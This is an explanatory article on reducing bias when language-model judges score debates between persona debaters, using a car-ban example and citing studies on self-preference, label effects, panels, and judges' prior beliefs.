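Changing two words raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points, but the first three judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Recognition explains only part of the improvement, because Mistral-Small-24B improved the most even though it had rarely recognised its own answers before the change.

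Much of the remaining preference may be unrelated to authorship. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the original set-up with three judges, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The two smaller judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, preferred other models' wrong answers to their own.

Mahbub and Feng next tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer in its own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both self-recognition and self-preference rose. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once it could no longer go by style. The paraphrase may also have made the correct answer less convincing, since the human quality check covered only the synonym swaps.

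Another test showed that the wording still mattered. The researchers paired the other model's correct answer with a reason written by the judge, and the judge's wrong answer with a reason written by the other model. The three strongest of the original five judges became more likely to choose the correct answer, so they were responding to which model had written the reason as well as to the answer it supported.

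Unlike the judges in these tests, a separate judge in a persona debate has written neither argument. The results suggest that rewording can weaken a clue, but they don't show how much it would reduce a bias against economists.

### Deleting self-references

The blinding procedure already applies the mildest remedy, which is to delete phrases such as "As an economist". This removes explicit labels but leaves every clue in the car-ban table.

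It is also the least risky. An editor who only deletes can't add a new reason, but can still remove one by accident. Someone can check the edit by comparing the two versions line by line to confirm that every reason and source is still there.

### Paraphrasing both arguments in one style

A stronger remedy is to have a separate model rewrite both arguments in the same plain style:

> Argument T9: A charge is better than a ban. It stops the least useful trips first, and people who need a vehicle for work can still drive.
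>
> Argument K4: A ban is better than a charge. Children near the market breathe exhaust on school days, and people who can afford a charge would continue to drive.

The paraphrase removed the accusing tone and the most revealing words, but it also removed some of the content. T9 is weaker because it has lost its objection to coercion, which was one of its two reasons. In K4, the claim that *only* a ban would give the children clean air has become the more cautious claim that a ban is better, which is easier to defend.

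The rewriting model can also introduce its own slant. It may fill gaps in an argument that it would rate as convincing and only summarise one that it wouldn't. Even a request for "neutral" prose can favour a side. The economist's usual style is already closer to measured language, so the campaigner's argument has to change more.

The developer can reduce these risks by having a model other than the judge, with no persona, rewrite each argument separately. The instructions should require it to keep every claim, qualification and source and to add nothing. The developer can check for slant by having a second model rewrite the same arguments. If K4 wins in one model's paraphrase and loses in the other's, the rewriting has affected the verdict.

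Mahbub and Feng checked in several ways whether the synonym swaps changed the answers' quality. Thirty people compared 500 answers before and after the swaps, making 2,500 judgments in total, and noticed no difference. LLM judges that had written neither answer also reacted much less to the swaps than judges assessing their own work. But two texts can be equally good and still mean different things, so checking quality is not enough when the texts are arguments.

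Their experiment with computer code had a better test of whether restyling preserved meaning. Another model changed the style of each program, and the researchers ran both versions on the same test cases, discarding the 2% of programs whose output changed. With the restyled code, Llama-3.3-70B was better at recognizing that its own solution was wrong when the competing solution came from any of five rival models, and did equally well with a sixth.

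A list of claims can serve a similar purpose for arguments as test cases do for code. Before the argument is paraphrased, a person or model lists each claim, how strongly the debater states it and what supports it. A checker who doesn't know the personas then marks what the paraphrase keeps, drops, changes or adds. In the car-ban example, this would catch the missing "coercion" and "only".

### Extracting claims and evidence into a fixed form

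The strongest remedy discards the prose and gives the judge only the contents of a form:

| Field | Argument T9 | Argument K4 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Charge drivers | Ban private cars |
| Main reason | A charge stops the least useful trips first | A charge lets people who can pay keep polluting |
| Fact offered | None | Children near the market breathe exhaust every school day |
| Source | None | None |
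| Value | Freedom from coercion | Children's health |

The form hides nearly all differences in tone and sentence structure. It also clearly shows that neither debater cited a source. Debaters in the CHAL framework already write their positions in a similar format, so no other model has to extract the claims.

A form can lose the connections between claims. T9 leaves out the plumber, although he answered the objection that a charge would stop people from working. A field for "objections answered" would include him, but every new field also restores some of the original wording.

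The choice of fields can also favour one side. A form with several fields for facts and none for values would leave out T9's objection to coercion. Adding a value field would restore the objection but make the libertarian viewpoint easier to recognise.

Extraction can also add claims. K4 implies that wealthy drivers would keep coming after the city introduces a charge, without specifying how many. An extractor might turn this into "a charge would not reduce pollution", a stronger claim that is easier to refute.

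One way to check a form is to have a model that hasn't seen the original reconstruct the argument from the form alone. A person then compares the reconstruction with the original. Missing steps suggest that something was lost, and new steps suggest that one of the models added something. The debater can also check its own entry if it is allowed only to correct mistakes, not to improve its case.

### The position as a clue

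Even a perfect form has to state whether the debater supports a charge or a ban, and that position can reveal something about the persona. Suppose, with invented figures, that an economist persona free to choose would defend the charge 90% of the time and the ban 10%, while a campaigner persona would defend the charge 20% of the time and the ban 80%.

The judge knows that one debater is an economist and the other a campaigner, but not which is which. If it reads only that T9 defends the charge, the probability that T9 is the economist is:

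0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82

Once the judge also reads that K4 defends the ban, the probability rises:

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97

The judge can identify the personas with almost complete certainty without seeing any of the debaters' wording. The developer can make this harder by not telling the judge which personas took part. K4 might then be a doctor, a parent or a campaigner, but the judge could still infer a broader outlook, such as support for markets or for strict environmental rules.

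The judge has to know what each side proposes to decide which proposal has better support, so hiding the positions would defeat the purpose of the debate. If a developer replaced "charge" and "ban" with "policy X" and "policy Y", the judge could no longer assess whether drivers would react as T9 predicts.

The developer can instead weaken the link between persona and position by assigning the sides at random. If the economist defends the ban in half of the debates, the judge can no longer identify the speaker from the position alone. However, the debaters would then often argue against the outlook that the developer chose them for. The judge might also still recognize the economist by its wording, for example if it defends the ban by describing exhaust as a cost that drivers impose on other people.

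## Offsetting labels that the judge can see

A developer can't always hide the debaters' roles from the judge. If a city has published the car-ban debate with each debater's role, a judge with web access may find the original. In other cases the judge needs to know the roles, for example to decide which debater better served its assigned group. In either case, the developer can leave the labels in place and try to offset their effect on the scores.

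### Swapping the labels and averaging the scores

In label swapping, the judge scores the debate twice, once with the true labels and once with them swapped, and the developer averages each argument's two scores. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the economist's argument (T9) merits 7.0 and the campaigner's (K4) 6.6. Suppose also that the label "libertarian economist" lowers any argument's score by 0.8 points and "environmental campaigner" raises it by 0.2.

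| Argument | Merit | True labels | Swapped labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T9, for a charge | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| K4, for a ban | 6.6 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

With the true labels, the weaker argument wins by 0.6 points. In the average over both labelings, T9 leads by 0.4 points, exactly its lead in merit. Each argument carried each label once, so both averages are 0.3 points too low, and the error no longer favours either side.

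The developer has to average the scores, because K4 wins the first run and T9 wins the second, so counting wins would produce a tie.

Swapping also has practical limits. A phrase such as "As an economist" would contradict the swapped heading, so the developer has to remove it first. A judge that recognises a published debate may notice that the labels are wrong. If the task is to assess how well K4 speaks for campaigners, a run that labels K4 an economist can't measure that. A developer who can swap labels can usually delete them too, so swapping is most useful when every argument must have a label, or when the judge penalises even a neutral one such as "unknown debater".

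### When a label clashes with an argument

The calculation assumed that a label moves every argument by the same amount. But a judge may also penalise a text that conflicts with the stance it expects from the source, as Deepseek Reasoner did with a statement for Taiwanese independence by "a person from China". Suppose T9 loses a further 1.2 points under the campaigner label because it opposes the ban. Its swapped score falls from 7.2 to 6.0, and the averages become:

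T9: (6.2 + 6.0) / 2 = 6.1

K4: (6.8 + 5.8) / 2 = 6.3

The weaker argument wins again. In general, a score has three parts:

score = merit + label effect + interaction between label and argument

Swapping labels reliably restores the order if label effects add to merit and do not interact with it. Interactions of equal size would also cancel. If K4 lost 1.2 points under the economist label too, its average would be 5.7 and T9 would again lead by 0.4. But equal penalties seem unlikely here, because an economist could defend a ban, while an environmental campaigner would rarely call a ban coercion.

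Unequal score changes between the two runs are a warning sign. If label effects only add to merit, swapping the labels should raise one argument's score by as much as it lowers the other's. In the table, T9 gains 1.0 and K4 loses 1.0. With the clash, T9 loses 0.2 and K4 loses 1.0, so something other than a fixed label effect must be changing the scores. We can't use these changes to correct the averages because they don't show which argument the clash affected.

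In Chae and colleagues' experiment with story ingredients, the effects of labels were close to additive. They paired a set picked by the judge's own model with a set picked by another model, choosing sets that the judge had rated almost equally without labels. They then presented each set under both labels. Sets labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 or 4.91 on the seven-point scale, depending on which model had really picked them, and sets labelled as another model's averaged 4.50 or 4.48. The interaction between label and true source was not significant on any of the four criteria.

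Swapping labels would have worked well in that experiment because a list of story ingredients doesn't defend a position, so no label could clash with it. Persona labels, however, lead the judge to expect a particular position, so a swapped label can clash with the argument.

Large label effects are a problem even when the label and text don't clash, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) rotated the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude so that each model's text appeared once under every name. Claude's text scored 60% under its own name and 18.48% as "Gemini". A text that started at 30% could not lose the same 41.5 points. Rotation is also the right design for a debate with three personas, because swapping the labels only once would leave out some combinations.

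### Telling the judge to ignore the label

An easier method is to add a sentence such as "Ignore the debaters' roles." Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested similar instructions on decisions about people. They wrote 65 scenarios, each posing a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, plus a blind version that mentioned neither gender nor race.

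The researchers measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". The table shows the average distance from the blind answer. A distance of 1 means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
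| Use only a redacted version, given later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The first three only partly reduced the differences between groups, and both models still favoured Black people. With the redacted version, the researchers no longer found a significant difference between groups, but the answers were still far from the blind ones. A developer who checks only whether two groups receive equal treatment would miss this shift.

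Part of the gap from blind judgments arose because both models said "yes" more often when told to ignore race and gender. In a debate, a similar rise in both debaters' scores would leave the winner unchanged. Overcorrection is more dangerous. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 without an instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 when asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender. A judge that normally marks economists down could likewise mark them up when told to disregard the role.

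Christian and Mazor then let each model send a redacted question to a fresh copy of itself. When the researchers supplied a copy's answer to a correctly redacted prompt, the models mostly accepted it, but they didn't reliably get such an answer on their own. Under the "ignore" instruction, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and 33% of its requests still contained gendered pronouns. A developer should therefore prepare the blind version and pass the resulting scores to the judge that sees the roles.

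The experiment used no debaters or personas, and both models are old by late-2026 standards. The party experiment with Austrian manifestos came closer to testing a persona label, and in it an instruction to disregard the source did not remove the source's effect.

### A second model that looks for bias

*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, to check the judge's verdict for bias. The detector reads the question, the candidate answers and the verdict, then writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the attempts reach a set limit.

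To train and test the detector, the researchers altered pairs or sets of answers to provoke four biases, without using persona labels. They cut the correct answer to a single line (length), reversed the order of the answers (position), added a false statement that 90% of people preferred the worse answer (bandwagon), or gave the correct answer a sad or angry tone and the wrong ones a cheerful tone (sentiment). They counted a verdict as biased if it was correct on the original answers and wrong on the altered ones.

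With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the researchers also compared the detector with a prompt that told the judge to avoid the bias being tested. The figures are accuracy, except for position bias, where they show how often the judge chose correctly in both orders.

| Bias | Judge alone | With instruction | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.2% | 57.6% | 94.0% |
| Position | 53.4% | 55.8% | 61.4% |
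| Bandwagon | 65.6% | 66.4% | 71.0% |
| Sentiment | 86.1% | 85.6% | 90.0% |

The instruction barely helped. The detector helped most with length, where the alteration was extreme, with the correct answer averaging two tokens and the wrong one 139. The bandwagon test most resembles a persona label because the misleading information is a remark about an answer, not part of it. On that test, the detector raised accuracy by 5.4 points for this judge and by an average of 9.9 across eight judges. On two benchmarks built by other researchers, the same detector raised bandwagon accuracy by only about 2 points, though a larger version raised it by 5 to 7.

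Adapting the detector to personas would require debates with a known correct answer, because training depends on knowing which verdicts became wrong. A researcher could attach persona labels to factual debates, but a detector trained on those might not detect bias in a dispute about values. The detector would also receive the label as input, so it could share the judge's bias, such as the assumption that a libertarian should oppose bans.

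### Nine strategies compared

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies on five judges. One was a plain prompt, and the others included scoring guides, step-by-step reasoning, reversing the order of the answers and using groups of judges. The paper studied position, length, formatting style and self-preference biases, so it didn't test persona labels either.

Its results from reversing the answer order are still relevant because the procedure resembles label swapping. The judge compared two answers in both orders, and Soumik recorded a tie whenever the verdicts differed. The table shows the judge's agreement with the reference verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot conversations, and LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one.

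| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a tie was often the right answer. A tie was never right on LLMBar, so the tie rule discarded correct verdicts there. Label swapping would have the same weakness if the developer declared a tie after every disagreement. In the first car-ban calculation, doing so would discard T9's deserved win, which averaging the scores preserves.

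The most successful strategy on MT-Bench combined reversed order with step-by-step reasoning and a scoring guide. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but it didn't reduce Claude's bias towards formatting. Soumik measured this bias on pairs with the same content, as the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for plain prose. The bias was 0.68 with the plain prompt, 0.73 with the combined strategy and 0.49 with step-by-step reasoning alone. Better agreement with people doesn't guarantee a smaller bias, so a developer who tries these strategies against persona labels should measure the label effect directly.

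### What a panel can and cannot cancel

A panel of judges reduces errors that differ from one member to the next. Each member's score can be written as:

score = merit + shared bias + individual error

Averaging the scores of *n* judges divides the typical size of their independent errors by √*n* but leaves their shared bias unchanged. If the shared bias is strong, a panel can do worse than one judge. Suppose every judge has the label effects from the first table, so that K4 leads by 0.6 points, and each score also has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. A single judge would pick T9, the better argument, about 24% of the time by chance. The average of nine judges would pick it only about 2% of the time.

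When several judges vote, biases that point in different directions can partly cancel. This would have happened in Popov's first test, where AI names swayed his three judges in different directions. Haverals and Martin's judges shared a preference for the "human" label, so a vote among them would not have removed it.

Agreement among a panel's judges is weak evidence that they share no bias. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three LLM judges agreed with one another more than three human annotators did, yet gave scores that were 0.21 points lower on average than the humans' scores. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five LLM judges with people on questions about culture. For answer quality, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. For two more subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% as high. Policy debates between personas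 are probably more like the subjective criteria.

### Jurors with personas of their own

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* reports that a jury with personas agreed with human verdicts on 86.1% of MT-Bench questions, compared with 82.7% for generic jurors. The choice of personas made little difference, as ten juries drawn at random from a pool of 50 personas averaged 85.9% agreement. Personas improved accuracy by 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and ethics, but by only 0.5 points on objective ones.

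The jurors had these personas. The debaters defended chatbot answers anonymously, so the result doesn't show that a diverse jury can resist a visible label such as "libertarian economist".

In a separate comparison, D3 tested how much came from the number of jurors and how much from their personas:

| Jury | Without personas | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| One juror | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Five jurors | 81.3% | 85.1% |

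Adding jurors seems to help more than adding personas, but voting probably doesn't explain the whole reported gain of 10.3 points. All jurors ran on GPT-4-Turbo, and pairs of persona jurors agreed on 89.5% of verdicts. If each were right 74.8% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on only about 62%. Voting can correct a juror only when the jury is split. With five jurors, two possible verdicts and 89.5% agreement, the average juror differs from the majority in at most 7% of cases, so voting could add at most 7 points. Some of the gain may come from the debate, because the 72.5% for one juror is identical to D3's result for a judge that reads no debate.

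### Panels that discuss before deciding

Discussion can spread one panel member's bias to the others, which a vote without discussion would not do. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied position, length and bandwagon bias, and the effect of making the judge reason through the task first. It used no persona labels, but every panel member saw the same misleading cue, much as every judge in a public debate would see the same label.

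The researchers measured the share of verdicts that stayed the same after they introduced the cue. This share fell for all four biases when a judge debated a critic. With DeepSeek-V3 as both judge and critic, 82.1% of MT-Bench verdicts stayed the same under reversed answer order before the debate, and 71.5% did after one round. The share recovered little in later rounds. Some of the fall could be random, since a longer exchange gives a verdict more chances to change and the measure doesn't distinguish random changes from those caused by bias.

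A "meta-judge", which reads several independent judgments and then decides, stayed within about 2% of a single judge's overall consistency. On a second set of questions, giving GPT-4o-mini four judgments raised its consistency under reversed order from 79.3% to 85.4%, but its consistency under bandwagon pressure rose only from 74.0% to 75.2%. The meta-judge may have helped less under bandwagon pressure because the false majority opinion pushed every judge the same way.

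Giving judges opposed roles can also move their scores further from human ratings. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, compared a single judge with a strict and a lenient judge that exchanged scores and reasons over several rounds. Six models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5. On average, the single judge was closer to human ratings than the pair. The typical error on essays was 0.64 for the single judge and 0.94 for the pair, and on summaries it was 0.68 and 0.81.

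The strict role influenced the discussion more than the lenient one. On essays, averaging the scores of separate strict and lenient judges would have given a result 0.33 points below the human mean, but the pair's scores after discussion were 0.59 below it. When both members had neutral instructions, the error on essays fell to 0.73, so the roles added more error than the discussion did. A lenient judge working alone had an even smaller error than the ordinary single judge (0.58 on essays), but ranked the texts less accurately. Human ratings were high in both sets, which may have reduced the lenient judge's error.

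Song and colleagues tested one kind of discussion between two members, not a vote by a larger jury, so their result doesn't contradict D3's. Other studies give little reason to expect that a larger panel alone will help much. Carro and colleagues found that most ways of combining LLM judges didn't significantly improve accuracy, and that expanding a panel from three to seven had no reliable benefit. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) compared a panel of three agents built on one model with a single agent, using six sets of claims to verify. The panel's results ranged from 8.5 points better to 4.4 points worse. The single agent used a different variant of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion.

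A developer who already uses a panel can add label swapping by showing half of the members the true labels and the other half the swapped ones. Each model should appear equally often in both halves, or the comparison will confound differences between models with the effect of the labels. The members should score separately, because a discussion would quickly reveal that they had read different labels.

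## What a judge without labels still brings to the verdict

Blinding removes persona information from the judge's input but doesn't change the judge's own opinions. A judge is neutral only if its opinion on the disputed question doesn't affect its scores. A blind judge can still favour the economist's position because the judge agrees with it.

In the car-ban debate, the blind judge gave the economist's argument (T9) 7.0 and the campaigner's (K4) 6.6. Suppose training gave the judge's model a bias toward road pricing that adds 0.5 points to any argument for a charge. On quality alone, T9 would have scored 6.5 and lost. The label effect would not reveal this bias, because the extra 0.5 points are in both the blind and the labelled score.

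The judge is reacting to the position and would add the same half point if the campaigner defended the charge, so this bias isn't persona contamination. But an economist persona would still win more often than its arguments justify, because it usually defends the charge.

### Scoring a claim and its opposite

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether models can rate an argument without rating its conclusion. They built ConvinceQA, a dataset of 27,756 persuasive arguments about 1,263 claims, of which 473 are matters of opinion, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful, such as stereotypes about a group. The arguments for and against each claim have matching structures, so a judge that looks only at how well an argument is made should score both sides about the same.

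The simplest test uses single, unsupported sentences. A model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a persuasiveness score of 1 out of 7. When "cannot" replaced "can", the score rose to 6, and the model praised the sentence for relying on evidence and scientific consensus, although it contains no evidence. Human raters gave both sentences a 1.

The difference between the two scores measures the influence of belief:

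belief gap = score of the negated claim − score of the original claim

All 15 models in the study rated harmful and false claims lower than their negated versions. On harmful claims, the average gap ranged from 0.78 points in Qwen3-4B to 2.56 in Aya-Expanse-8B. DeepSeek v3.2, a larger model, still had a gap of 2.51. The largest gap in any condition was 3.4 points, more than half the six-point range between the lowest and highest scores.

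A judge's own beliefs could also outweigh the quality of the argument. Zahraei and colleagues report that a bare assertion that matched a model's training scored 6 or 7, while a well-crafted argument for the opposite view scored 1 or 2. A debater might therefore win just by stating its position if the judge already agrees with that position.

In the bleach example, the gap in the models' scores remained when the prompt ruled out reading "persuasive" as "likely to convince readers". Under that reading, a high score for the true sentence could be justified, because most readers already believe that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, point to psychological research in which people's prior beliefs affected how they interpreted an argument, but the human raters in the bleach example set their beliefs aside.

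### Instructions and stated reasons

Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None of them closed the gap on harmful claims or misinformation. An explicit instruction to keep belief and evaluation separate widened the gap in 35–43% of conditions.

The researchers then read the models' reasons for giving unsupported assertions a score of 5 or more. In 1% of cases, the model cited specific studies that the text didn't mention. In 11%, it appealed to an unnamed consensus or to experts. In the other 88%, its reasons mentioned the missing evidence, but it gave a high score anyway. One model rated "You cannot tell a person's sexual orientation by how they look or act" 6 out of 7, writing that the sentence lacked support but was a "generally accepted truth".

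These explanations are more useful to a developer than the ones in the authorship experiments, which almost never included the label that had influenced the judge. Here the flaw often appears next to the score, so a developer can search them for phrases such as "lacks evidence" and check whether both debaters lost points for the same fault.

### Training a model to admire a man who does not exist

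The results so far don't show whether the models respond to their beliefs or to the truth. "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" is both true and something the models believe, so a judge that is good at recognizing accurate claims would produce the same gap as a prejudiced one.

To separate the two, Zahraei and colleagues invented a man called Dr. Soriel Anvik. They trained one copy of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticising him. They then compared each copy's persuasiveness ratings before and after training.

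| Text | Training documents | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Soriel Anvik is honest." | Praise | 1 | 6 |
| A strong argument against him | Praise | 7 | 1 |
| "Soriel Anvik is a criminal." | Criticism | 1 | 7 |
| "Soriel Anvik is compassionate." | Criticism | 7 | 1 |

This experiment supports a causal claim because the researchers changed the model's belief and kept the texts the same. Anvik doesn't exist, so no rating of him can be more accurate than another. A general change in strictness can't explain the result, because a more generous model would also have raised its score for the argument against Anvik. After training on praise, the model lowered that score, and training on criticism had the opposite effect.

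The table shows extreme cases, so the average shift of about 1.0 to 1.7 points is a better estimate of the effect. Some of the largest swings may also reflect erratic ratings before training, when the model rated "is honest" a 1 and "is compassionate" a 7, although both were unsupported statements about a stranger.

The training was also much more concentrated than anything a model normally receives about one person. The model went through the praise 40 times and the criticism 500 times, though the criticism already had a visible effect after 100 passes. The experiment therefore shows that an acquired belief can change a judge's ratings, but not how strongly an ordinary opinion about road pricing would change them. It also covers only one small model.

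Developers can introduce such a belief unintentionally. A city might train a judge on its planning documents to teach it about local traffic. If those documents praise car-free streets, the judge could start rating arguments for the ban as more persuasive, and an ordinary test of its abilities would not show the change.

A model's general training can have a similar effect. Zahraei and colleagues compared versions of Tulu-3 saved after successive training stages. The gap on misinformation was 2.44 points after training to imitate example answers, 3.29 after training on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and 3.14 after a final stage with automatically checked tasks. The researchers blame the training data more than the method, but the second stage changed both, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

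### The same bias in essays and debates

Rating how persuasive a sentence is is an unusual task, so Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test in three other tasks, using 100 false claims and 100 harmful stereotypes. In the first, the model checked a false claim against an authoritative document that supported it. In the second, it graded well-written essays with the same structure but opposite conclusions. In the third, it judged two debaters whose speeches had the same structure, with the order swapped as a control.

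The table covers the four models with published figures for all three tasks. The essay and debate columns give score differences on harmful claims.

| Model | Belief overrode the document | Essay with the disfavoured conclusion | Debater on the true side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | −3.40 | +2.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | −2.76 | +2.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | −0.24 | +0.62 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 19% | −0.76 | +0.36 |

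Llama-3.1-8B nearly always favored its own belief over the document but hardly lowered the essays' scores. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that is fair in one task will be fair in another.

The debate result is the most relevant to a persona debate, and here too, asking for reasons could increase the judge's bias. OLMo-3-7B's preference for the true side rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points when the prompt asked for its reasoning, because it then based that reasoning on factual accuracy rather than on how the speeches were built.

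Favouring the true side is a fault only if the judge's task is to assess how well each side argues. A judge that has to find the correct answer should use its background knowledge. Favouring one side does more harm in a dispute about values, where no fact supports the judge's preference. The published gaps for single models concern falsehoods and stereotypes, which safety training specifically teaches models to reject, so they are a poor guide to how strongly a model would favour one side of a dispute over traffic policy.

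### Questions on which people disagree

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, studied questions closer to the car-ban debate. They collected about 900 questions from ten datasets, covering moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste, social norms, unsolved scientific problems and ambiguous cases of cause or meaning. One question is whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

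Five models handled the questions in four ways. The researchers defined a neutral response separately for each:

| Task | Neutral response |
|---|---|
| Answering the question | Calling it debatable or accepting both sides |
| Scoring each side's text separately | Giving both texts the same score from 0 to 10 |
| Comparing the two texts | Declaring a tie |
| Judging a three-round debate | Declaring a tie |

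The prompts explicitly allowed a neutral answer or a tie, because GPT-4o had usually picked a side in early tests without that option. Copies of the same model wrote the texts and played the debaters. The texts for the scoring and comparison tasks were limited to 100 words.

The models were most neutral when they answered the questions themselves. The next table shows how many percentage points lower the share of neutral responses was in the other tasks, for controversial questions such as whether an immigration law is good for the country.

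| Model | Scoring separately | Comparing | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −46 | −84 | −75 |
| GPT-4o | −61 | −79 | −58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −55 | −90 | −71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −66 | −96 | −35 |
| Mistral 7B | −68 | −87 | −59 |

A developer who gets a balanced answer from a model on whether cities should ban cars has therefore learned little about how it will judge a debate on the subject. Every model was more neutral after a debate than after comparing two short texts, perhaps because longer arguments made both sides look stronger. Neutrality also depended on the kind of question. When Claude 3.5 Haiku scored texts about ambiguous causes one at a time, it was neutral 50 percentage points more often than when it answered directly.

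A neutral judge can still pick a winner. People may be evenly split on a car ban while one debater argues badly, and the judge should then score that debater lower. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges paid close attention to reasoning and presentation, and often gave equal scores when both sides argued well. When GPT-4o saw only "Yes" and "No" instead of full texts, it gave both very low scores and became extremely neutral. If its verdicts depended only on which answer it agreed with, it could have favored that answer here too.

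Other observations do suggest that the judges have settled preferences. On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, they tended to side with "no". In moral dilemmas, they often favoured saving the larger number of people. The same habit could help a debater arguing as an economist who counts the costs and benefits of a ban.

The researchers also had every model judge debates between copies of every other model. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared ties in 8–11% of debates, whichever model was arguing, and Llama 3.1 8B in 62–65%. Changing the debaters changed a judge's share of ties by at most 7 points. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the debaters. But the figures show only how readily each judge declares a tie. A judge could keep the same share of ties while changing which side wins the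 other debates.

All five models are old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages may not hold for current judges.

### Free will judged by logic and by ethics

A developer can also change a judge's preferences through its scoring standards. Giovannelli and Kent did this in CHAL, the debate framework that withholds persona descriptions from its judge. They had an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist debate whether free will exists, ten times under each of three settings.

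In one setting, the judge considered only logic, including fallacies and whether unlikely claims had enough evidence. In another, it considered only Kantian ethics, which requires treating people as ends in themselves and following rules that everyone could follow. In the third, it weighted the two equally. The debater with the higher average score across all exchanges won. Debaters gained points for successful challenges and defences and lost points for failed ones.

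| Standards | Empiricist wins | Supernaturalist wins | Unresolved exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7.8% |
| Both equally | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11.8% |
| Ethics | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 73.2% |

The wins under ethics add up to 11, presumably because one debate was a tie.

Individual rulings show how the standards changed the outcome. Under the logic standard, the Empiricist objected that nobody has replicable evidence of a non-physical soul, and won that exchange 0.8 to 0.3. Under the ethics standard, the Empiricist argued that brain activity predicts decisions before people are aware of making them. The judge gave this position 0.1 and the Supernaturalist's 0.9. Without assessing the evidence, it ruled that denying free will undermines people's standing as moral agents.

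When all considerations had equal weight, the judge once wrote that the Empiricist's brain-stimulation evidence had answered the objection, but still ruled for the Supernaturalist on ethical grounds. Such reversals were rare because most exchanges had no ethical content. For the same reason, the judge left nearly three-quarters of the exchanges unresolved when it could consider only ethics.

The topic, the model, the debaters' names and their opening positions were the same in all three settings, so the change in standards caused the reversal.

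Part of the effect may have come from changes in the arguments. The debaters revised their positions after each round in response to the verdicts, so they no longer argued the same case under every standard. Having the judge score the same finished transcripts three times, once under each standard, would show how much the standards matter when the text is fixed.

The Supernaturalist's nine wins were also narrow. Its average score under ethics was 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.07 for the Empiricist. Under logic, the Empiricist had averaged 0.25 and the Supernaturalist −0.07.

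Giovannelli and Kent acknowledge that Kantian ethics gives an advantage to anyone who affirms free will, because it treats free choice as the basis of morality. Choosing this standard for a debate about free will therefore largely decides who wins.

### A judge with no viewpoint

One response to these results is to look for a judge whose opinions don't influence its verdict at all. In a real dispute over a car ban, drivers and parents could both accept such a judge without first agreeing on how much freedom or clean air is worth. Developers can also compare models by this standard, preferring a judge with a belief gap of 0.8 points to one with a gap of 2.5.

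Giovannelli and Kent hold that no system based on language models can guarantee value-neutral reasoning. In CHAL, a user can set the weight for ethics to zero, but the model still has the values it absorbed from its training text and human feedback, and those values can affect how it scores logic.

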